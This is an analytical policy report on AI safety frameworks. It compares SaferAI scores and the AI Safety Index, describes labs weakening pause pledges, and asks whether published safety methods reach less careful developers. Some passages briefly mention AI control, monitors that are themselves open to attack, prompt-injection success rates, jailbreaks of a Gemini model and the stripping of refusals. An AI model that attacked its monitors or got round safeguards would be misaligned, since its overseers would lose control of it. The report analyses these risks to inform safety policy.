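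The EU still has some influence, because it can reach the developers' customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer explicitly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. The duties would then fall on a business with European offices and revenue, which the Commission can question and fine. That business could make test results a condition of its contract with the developer, and a Chinese lab that depends on foreign customers would have a commercial reason to produce them.

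## Measuring the gap between available and deployed practice

A regulator or business customer who wants less careful developers to catch up needs to know how far behind they are. Two non-profits publish scores that help. SaferAI compares each company's safety framework with the best promises any company has made, and the Future of Life Institute grades a wider range of company conduct. Neither score measures how many people a safety technique protects.

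### The peer ceiling

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, revised in March 2026, scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries that have managed serious dangers for decades, such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the largest risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on that criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if it covers it in exemplary detail. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

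Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. Magic scored 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

Scores this low could mean that the test is unreasonable, and SaferAI accepts that its criteria hold a young industry to the standards of much older ones. Its "peer ceiling" avoids this problem by comparing companies only with each other. SaferAI took the highest score any company earned on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights, which gave 54%. A company could therefore reach three times the median by copying the best existing clause on every criterion, and even Anthropic would gain 20 points.

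The table shows the calculation for three imaginary firms and four criteria that count equally.

| Criterion | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause at a danger level | 90 | 25 | 0 | 90 |
| Outside audit | 50 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Anonymous reporting for staff | 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Search for unknown risks | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 25 | 62.5 |

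The peer ceiling is 62.5 and the median firm scores 40, so the gap is 22.5 points. Firm A leads but could still gain 12.5 points by adopting B's audit and C's reporting channel. No firm can learn much from the others about searching for unknown risks, because none of them does it well.

SaferAI's real results also include some practices that companies could copy and others that nobody has worked out yet.

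| Part of the framework | What it covers | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, who checks them, and what the company makes public | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment | Safeguards, security and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification | Which dangers the company looks for and how they could cause harm | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable and which test results trigger action | 39% | 17% | 22 |

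Governance has the largest gap. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy, but few have. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, while nine of the twelve companies scored zero. In analysis and evaluation, even the best frameworks are weak, possibly because nobody yet has good methods for measuring these risks. SaferAI suggests that governance needs wider adoption of existing practices, while analysis needs new methods. Publishing more frameworks would help mainly with governance.

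The 54% figure is probably somewhat too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers leaders in capability. SaferAI notes that these companies may face less pressure to carry out their commitments, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which received some of the top scores.

Using the highest of twelve scores as the ceiling can also exaggerate the gap, because that score may be a mistake. If all twelve frameworks deserved 50% on a criterion and the scorers misjudged one as 75%, the ceiling would be 75% and the median still 50%. The measured gap would be 25 points when the true gap was zero.

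### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: testing for dangerous abilities, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for AI that matches or exceeds human ability, governance, and information sharing.

The Future of Life Institute collects public evidence and sends each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then grade the domains they know about, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains for an overall score. The table compares these scores with those from the institute's December 2025 edition.

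| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | July grade | Answered the July survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F | No |
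| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | – | F | No |

The institute's scorecard gives OpenAI a C, while its text gives a C+ for the same score.

The institute's December press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described a clear and growing divide between the top three companies and the rest. That gap has since widened from about 1.3 points to 1.5, almost entirely because the average of the lower group fell. The average of the top three slipped from 2.35 to 2.32, while the average of the other five companies included in both editions dropped from 1.08 to 0.84.

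Meta was the only company to improve, rising from sixth place to fourth. It answered the survey for the first time, added loss of control to its safety framework and ran more internal and external evaluations. Its grade for current harms fell, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It had answered the December survey but not the July one. Reviewers found no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and criticised reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children and to "nudify" real people. DeepSeek lost slightly more points than xAI. Reviewers found little or nothing to assess in how it tests for dangerous abilities.

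Small changes between editions of the Index mean little because two reviewers left the panel, another joined, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't include Z.ai's later decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3. The Index also doesn't cover Moonshot, which reduced Kimi's hacking ability after that date.

### When the leaders retreat

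All of these scores compare followers with leaders, but the leaders have loosened their own commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges to pause. One reviewer for the July Index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Since version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic has promised only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. It can also justify going ahead partly by comparing its risks and safeguards with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the decision.

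OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risk that other developers' models already create. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's most serious danger level depends partly on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall below that level if a rival's model is equally dangerous.

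One argument for these clauses is that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors carry on with weaker safeguards, a point SaferAI attributes to the Frontier Model Forum. A careful company that stops alone also leaves the market to those competitors. But one company's lower standard then gives the others a reason to lower theirs, as with the release of gpt-oss.

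In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

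#### How a gap can shrink without progress

Suppose Firm A in the earlier example weakens its promise to pause, and its score on that criterion falls from 90 to 50. Its average drops to 40, and the peer ceiling falls to 52.5 because 50 is now the best score on pausing. The median is still 40, so the gap shrinks from 22.5 points to 12.5 although no firm has improved. Anyone tracking only the gap would think the followers were catching up.

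Something similar could happen to SaferAI's real figures. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the company removed its unilateral pledge. Scoring the new version would probably lower the ceiling for pausing, unless another company's clause scored just as high.

Similarly, a single grade in the Index can rise because a company's document is more thorough, even though the company has weakened its commitments. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July. The July reviewers condemned the company for weakening its most restrictive promise, but they praised the framework's detailed definitions and risk levels and its provision for outside review.

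New versions written around legal deadlines also need to be checked for weakened commitments. SaferAI found that xAI's August 2025 revision of its safety framework was weaker than the February draft in several places. The draft had promised outside testing of safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement. The revision dropped the outside testing and said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed capability thresholds, including some for hacking that Grok 4 had exceeded when it was released a month earlier.

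Google DeepMind made similar changes. Its previous framework defined one danger level partly by AI research progressing at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024, and named the three councils that reviewed decisions. The new one refers instead to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" and an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI acknowledges that a company may simplify its public text while improving its internal practices. It suggests that companies publish a list of changes with reasons, and notes that Anthropic did explain its February revision at length.

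### What the scores miss

#### Documents and practice

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates three questions that a single score can conflate: whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. SaferAI's score mostly measures what a framework contains. A company could score well for having a danger threshold even if it set that threshold so high that no test result would ever reach it.

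The score also doesn't show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI acknowledges both limits, but says that its criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. It adds that fines under California's SB 53 may narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do.

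The Index includes some evidence of behaviour, such as results on safety benchmarks, but the institute says these should count only as a minimum. Google DeepMind ranked third in the Index in July, the same month that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported how cheaply testers had broken Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

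#### Rewards for openness

Information sharing accounts for a sixth of the Index. A company could raise its grade there from F to B+ without changing any model, which would add 0.55 points to its overall score, about as much as xAI lost between the two editions. The domain's ten indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute lists among its projects.

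The Future of Life Institute replies that companies control what they disclose, so it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to choose indicators that would reveal meaningful differences, and its survey lets companies supply missing evidence. The institute also rewards openness deliberately, because it wants to make companies' practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on them.

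There is some sign that the pressure works. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and noted that more than half had taken part. But this is the impression of someone who runs the survey, and four of the companies with weak records still didn't answer it.

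#### Judgement

The size of a gap depends on how the scorer weights the criteria. If the promise to pause counted for 40% in the imaginary example and each other criterion for 20%, the ceiling would rise to 68 and the median would fall to 37. The gap would grow from 22.5 points to 31 with no change in the firms' documents.

Published ratings disagree for similar reasons. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI explains that it scored only the companies' frameworks, and that Meta's has more explicit commitments while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording.

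SaferAI addresses the problem of judgement by publishing its reasons. One researcher scored each criterion, two others checked the scores for consistency, and the notes on each company total more than 100,000 words, so readers can dispute any score. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Alaga and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. Publishing both rounds of grades would show which disagreements remained after discussion.

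Axios also points out that several of the institute's reviewers are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns probably affect the grades for plans to control future AI, where no company scored above D+. They matter less for checking whether a company has published a framework.

Mistral objects that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for one indicator, protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which is much harder for a company that releases its weights. But Mistral received an F in five of the six domains, partly because it had published no framework. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also release open weights, scored more than twice as high.

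#### Missing developers

SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework for severe risks, which left out eight of the twenty Seoul signatories. Counting those eight as zero would lower the median from 18% to 10.5% and widen the gap from 36 points to 43.5. Including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which never signed, would add three more zeros.

The Index does grade companies that publish nothing, but it selects most companies by how capable their models are. It leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, as well as people who remove refusals from other developers' models and post the modified versions. Collecting evidence on each company takes time, so a rating this detailed will always cover few companies.

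### What a better measure would record

These ratings cover a company's practices as a whole, so they can't show how far any one safety technique has spread. Measuring that would require recording, for each technique, when its inventors published it, when each developer first used it in a deployed model, how well it worked in tests, and what share of use it covers. The table shows what is known about four techniques.

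| Technique | Published | First reported use elsewhere | Tested effect | Share of use covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Alibaba, July 2024, and DeepSeek, December 2024 | DeepSeek reported better-rated answers, not safer ones | Unknown |
| Direct preference optimisation | May 2023 | Hugging Face, October 2023, and DeepSeek, January 2024 | Depends on whether the training pairs favour refusals | Unknown |
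| Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it | August 2025 | None found among models popular in October 2025 | Reveals danger but doesn't reduce it | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, the 20b guard | October 2025 | Discord, during testing | Judged 43.6% of items correctly under every policy | About one download for every 125 of gpt-oss-20b |

DeepSeek reported using direct preference optimisation eight months after the method was published, and Alibaba reported using constitutional AI 19 months after publication. Developers usually describe their training when they release a model, so they may have adopted these methods sooner than the dates suggest.

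Testers should measure a technique's effect by comparing the same model with and without it, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. For open-weight models, testers should repeat the comparison after fine-tuning. Someone other than the developer should run the tests.

With these entries, a researcher could calculate how much protection a technique provides across the market:

protection = sum over developers of (share of use × tested effect)

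Suppose three developers account for 50%, 30% and 20% of use. The first uses a technique that stops 90% of harmful requests, the second uses a poor version that stops 40%, and the third doesn't use it. Weighted by use, the share of harmful requests stopped is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 0%, or 57%. If all three matched the best version, the share would be 90%, so the gap is 33 points. This measures the gap in harmful requests rather than clauses in a document. If the first developer weakened its version, the share stopped would fall even if the gap narrowed, so a researcher should publish both figures.

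The average suits accidents and casual misuse, because people in those cases use whichever model they already have. A determined attacker would pick the third developer's model if it was capable enough, so the record should also show the weakest tested protection among models above a given level of ability.

Outside testers can already measure a technique's effects, and services such as OpenRouter can count the traffic they handle. It is harder for outsiders to establish when a developer first used a technique. Alaga and colleagues propose audits by people with access to confidential documents and key staff, and the EU's AI Office can now demand documents from developers that sell in Europe.

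The share of model use covered by a safety technique is hardest to measure for open-weight models, because there is no public record of their use on private machines. A researcher could estimate it by testing a sample of the most downloaded versions on Hugging Face, including ones modified by others, and weighting each result by downloads. The estimate would be rough, since downloads are a poor guide to use, but it would include modified models that the company ratings leave out.

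## Does sharing reach the least careful developers?

Leading labs that publish safety methods often hope competitors will pick them up. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on risks from advanced AI, described this strategy in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). He wants Anthropic to make risk-reducing measures cheap and practical, then "export" them to other companies. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and acknowledges that he isn't neutral.

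The case for exporting safety methods has five premises:

1. Leading labs publish safety methods that matter.
2. Less careful developers can use these methods at a cost they can bear.
3. They choose to use them.
4. The methods work in their hands and stay in place.
5. Total risk depends heavily on the least careful developers.

If all five conditions hold, publishing safety methods lowers total risk. But the conditions are in tension, because if the least careful developers cause most of the risk, the developers it matters most to reach are also the least likely to choose a safety method.

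### Do leading labs publish what matters?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) judged that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He worried more about sharing algorithms and code, because that narrows the gap between competitors. A leading lab would then find it harder to pause, or to use a safety measure that slows its model, without losing its lead. With enough teams near the front, he expected at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

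Safety methods often reveal more than how to make AI safer. RLHF, for example, also made chatbots commercially useful. Governments have the same problem when they work together on safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists the risks that joint research speeds up AI everywhere or helps a rival catch up. Joint research can also expose secrets. For example, two countries estimating how much damage AI hacking could do to power grids might have to show each other how their grids work.

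An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) produces the opposite result in an extreme case. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead by racing, so labs would slow down. Real releases come late and leave things out, so they can bring competitors closer without removing the reason to race. Bostrom's worry therefore seems the better guide to partial openness.

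Some important material isn't public, so small developers can't copy it. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not release it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. On 9 September a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

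### Can less careful developers afford it?

Karnofsky argues that a company can get large safety benefits for a very small "safety tax", meaning the speed, money or quality it gives up. He describes trying an idea inside Anthropic, finding a hundred ways it breaks, and fixing them all. That work is useful to companies that follow, because with only the original idea, they would have to find the hundred problems themselves.

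A method that is cheap for Anthropic may still be useless to an open-weight developer. Constitutional Classifiers, one of Anthropic's examples, are filters that make it much harder to get past a model's safeguards. Like other guard models, they do little to protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe the safeguards for open-weight models as still immature in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Open-weight developers, who can't recall their models, therefore have the fewest useful methods to copy.

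### Why would a developer decline a free method?

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A few weeks is too short to judge whether other developers will adopt such tests, but tampering tests were still rare in spring 2026. Publishing a method can remove only some of the reasons a developer might not use it.

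#### Lost performance

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, distinguishes two ways to make a developer's models safer. One is better techniques, which provide more safety for the same sacrifice. The other is a larger "safety budget", meaning the developer is willing to sacrifice more. Publication can supply better techniques but does little to increase the budget. It therefore works for methods that require almost no sacrifice, such as training a model to reason about a safety policy, but not for tamper-resistant training, which damages a model's general ability.

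#### Engineering time

Publication helps most here, especially when it includes working code. Direct preference optimisation spread quickly once Hugging Face added it to a free library. Guard models and other add-on tools also need maintenance after publication because, as François and colleagues point out, new uses of AI appear so quickly that the tools are difficult to keep up to date. A research lab that has moved on to its next paper may not do this work.

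#### Scarce computing power for testing

A safety method can be free to use, but testing it takes chips, which Chinese labs say they are short of. Outsiders can do some of the testing by running open weights on their own computers, as the British and American government institutes do. But they usually get the weights only when everyone else does, so their results arrive too late for the developer to hold the model back.

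#### No customer demand

Businesses pay for features that protect them, such as resistance to hijacking, but few would pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else attack a third party. Publishing a safety method won't create demand for it, though publishing comparable test results might if buyers care about their suppliers' reputation.

#### Disbelief in the risk

Karnofsky thinks that too many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win. He rejects the view, held by many people who worry about AI, that the companies would all prefer to go slower but fear losing to the others. If he is right, these companies have little interest in better safety techniques, because the techniques address risks they don't believe in or don't care about.

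Evidence about the risk could change some minds. According to Redwood Research, it works best on developers who share a safety researcher's values but expect less danger. Karnofsky constantly tells people that he finds the situation terrifying, and he sees little effect. But the leading companies' conditional support for a slowdown in 2026 suggests that they may be more willing to act on the risk than he thought.

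#### Being behind

A company's position in the AI race may matter as much as its beliefs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the result suggests that developers who are behind have an extra reason to skip precautions, which publishing a safety method doesn't remove.

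A leader could instead offer to share some technology if a laggard leaves the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader gains from such a deal. This works only when the two aren't too close in ability, so a fast follower such as Moonshot would have little reason to accept.

### Does what they adopt work and last?

A half-hearted developer can adopt a good method badly. *Ten people on the inside*, an earlier essay by the Redwood article's author, describes a "rushed unreasonable developer" that is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In the essay's main scenario, about ten employees worry about catastrophic risk while the company as a whole pays lip service to it. They may be the best audience for published methods, because they have no time to invent their own and their managers are most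 likely to approve tested methods that take few resources.

Pressure from regulators, the press or its own staff can also lead a company to choose measures that impress them, whether or not those measures reduce risk much. Redwood Research calls the worst cases "safety theater" and favours methods that outsiders can check, such as AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developer. A reader replied below the article that models' growing hacking ability could undo much of the progress, because the monitors themselves are open to attack.

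Adopting safety techniques carefully doesn't guarantee success. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, even against leading developers' models. The leaders are also not a stable standard to copy, since several have weakened their own pledges to pause.

### How much does the least careful developer matter?

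Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, raised the main objection to exporting safety techniques. Anthropic might develop good methods and some companies might copy them, but the worst company could still decide the outcome.

Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a grave accident in any year, and a fifth has a 10% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

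1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 ≈ 13.5%

| Who halves their risk | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.5% |
| The four careful firms | 11.8% |
| The careless firm | 8.7% |
| All five | 6.9% |

Cutting the careless firm's risk from 10% to about 8.2% would reduce the joint risk as much as halving the risk at each of the other four. Even a poor copy of a good method could therefore reduce the joint risk more than a large improvement at the firms that invented it. But if the careless firm adopts none of the methods, the joint risk can't fall below 10%, however careful the others become.

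These results depend on some strong assumptions.

**The careless firm may be less capable.** Its accident might then do only a tenth as much damage as a careful firm's, or 10 units of harm instead of 100. In that case, the four careful firms together cause an average of 4 units of harm a year, and the careless firm causes 1. Halving the careful firms' risk saves 2 units a year, while halving the careless firm's saves half a unit. The savings would be equal if the careless firm's accident did 40% as much damage as a careful firm's. The damage is probably closer to equal when followers are only a few months behind.

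**Only the winner's safety may matter.** *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which firms race to build the first AI that transforms society. In the model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so a careless firm that loses does no harm. But each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. A published safety method that slows firms down less than existing methods would weaken this temptation, including for the firms in front.

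**Accidents may have a common cause.** Bostrom warns that if several labs build on the same design, their systems may all have the same flaw. Suppose all five firms adopt one published method that halves each firm's own risk but has a hidden flaw with a 2% yearly chance of causing accidents at all of them at once. The yearly chance of at least one accident would still fall from 13.5% to 8.7%, and the flaw would need a yearly chance of about 7% to cancel the benefit. But the chance that all five firms have an accident in the same year would rise from one in a billion to about 2%, which matters if the world is relying on some firms' systems to contain the others'.

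**Attackers can choose their model.** Suppose the same percentages are each model's chance of giving a terrorist enough help to succeed. A terrorist who can compare the models will pick the least safe one, so the risk is 10%. Halving the chance at the four careful firms wouldn't change that, but halving it at the careless firm would lower the risk to 5%. If a sixth firm is as careless as the fifth, improving only one of them doesn't help, because the terrorist will use the other's model. A published safeguard would have to reach every developer of capable open-weight models and survive tampering.

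One developer's carelessness may spread to others. Developers who judge a release only by what it adds to existing risk can lower their standards step by step, a "boiling frog" scenario that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns about. If the careless firm's releases lead the four careful firms to let their own risk rise from 1% to 2% each, the joint risk rises to 17%. Improving the careless firm's safety would then also help keep the others careful.

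### Can the methods arrive by another route?

A safety method can reach users even if the model's developer never adopts it. Karnofsky's favourite comparison is to animal welfare campaigns that asked companies to sell only cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy, the funder he used to run, paid for them. Changing the law was difficult, but he recalls that about ten protesters could get a company to promise, and that companies kept perhaps half or more of their promises. He thinks similar pressure could work on AI developers.

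But those campaigns mostly targeted companies that buy eggs, such as grocers and fast-food chains, rather than egg farms. The closest equivalents in AI are the companies that host models, resell them or build products on them. These companies have more to lose from bad publicity than a developer that already ignores it. xAI, for example, kept operating after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and attracted wide press coverage.

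#### Hosts and cloud providers

Hosts such as Cloudflare and DeepInfra sell a guard model separately. If they ran it on every request by default, they would protect people using DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models without needing either company's agreement. Large cloud providers could also refuse to list a model until someone had tested it under tampering. A host that took either step would risk losing customers to competitors and could not control copies run elsewhere.

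#### Customers

Foreign buyers may be able to influence Chinese labs. Graylin and colleagues report that ordinary text services earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. A European company that made test results a condition of buying would therefore have some influence. DeepSeek would be harder to influence because it is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model.

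Customers can also demand only the safety measures that a seller is willing to discuss. Graylin found that Chinese contacts were unlikely to respond to proposals about AI escaping human control, but might be more open to joint work against people who misuse AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. Methods for preventing misuse may therefore spread more widely than methods for detecting deception.

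#### Tools that work by default

Some improvements spread through shared tools, so people adopt them without making a separate decision about safety. The corrected version of the coding test SWE-bench spread this way. A safeguard in Alibaba's Qwen models could spread much further, because most new modified models on Hugging Face are built on Qwen. If Alibaba filtered hazardous biology out of Qwen's pretraining data, those modified models would start without that knowledge.

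Licence terms are a weaker way to pass on safety rules. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

### What the leading labs get back

Bengio and colleagues find that developers of closed models also frequently adopt techniques and risk-reduction practices from open-weight work. Open projects release improved preference-training data and code that anyone can use, including the companies that first made RLHF popular. François and colleagues give the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside Google's open-weight Gemma models.

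Since researchers can take open weights apart without asking permission, even a careless developer can contribute to safety research just by publishing them.

### The case for sharing even if the worst firms ignore it

In the example above, halving the risk at the four careful firms cut the total by about an eighth, although the fifth firm's risk stayed the same. Karnofsky concedes that Wiblin's objection is largely right if nobody copies Anthropic, but he thinks partial uptake is valuable. He imagines that the most successful companies take reasonable precautions, the firms behind them take fewer, and a few irresponsible ones take none. The best-protected AI systems would then run most of the economy and could help detect and obstruct the dangerous ones. He points out that police face more restrictions than criminals, yet most countries have reasonable law and order because the police have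 more resources.

Wiblin replied that biological weapons may be an exception, because one attacker might do more damage than many defenders can prevent. A reckless company might also pull so far ahead that the others can't stop it. Karnofsky accepts that the argument holds only if the irresponsible firms are behind, and Bostrom would add that the protective systems must not share a flaw with the dangerous ones.

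Publishing safety techniques has other benefits that don't depend on the least careful firms adopting them. A regulator can only require a method that exists, and a working example makes it harder for companies to claim that a rule is impractical. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that working together gives each lab a stake in the others' safety and reduces hostility between them. There is also a precedent in computer security, where most experts think that free tools help defenders more than attackers, according to an American government agency quoted by François and colleagues.

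### The case that sharing gives false comfort

Publishing a safety method may not solve a problem if the developers most likely to cause it don't adopt the method. This is largely the case for misuse of open-weight models, because an attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards.

The hope of spreading safety measures to other developers is also a reason given for continuing to build more powerful AI. Karnofsky argues that only a company at the frontier can reduce risk in certain ways, including by spreading measures that take few resources. Critics reply that Anthropic's presence at the frontier speeds up the race. If followers mostly copy the methods that improve their products, the hope of spreading safety measures becomes a weaker justification, but Karnofsky's other reasons, such as learning what advanced models can do and telling the public, don't depend on followers copying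 anything.

Even if every developer adopted the published safety techniques, that might not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Gan models the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a deliberately pessimistic figure taken from a forecasting group's worked example. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance would fall to 53.6%. A rule for all three labs that stretched the period to 69 months would lower it to 4.1%. If only one lab slowed down, the risk would fall much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

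These are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan's main case assumes that every month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge. Publishing better methods could raise that amount, so if every lab used them, they might achieve more than extra computing power does in the model.
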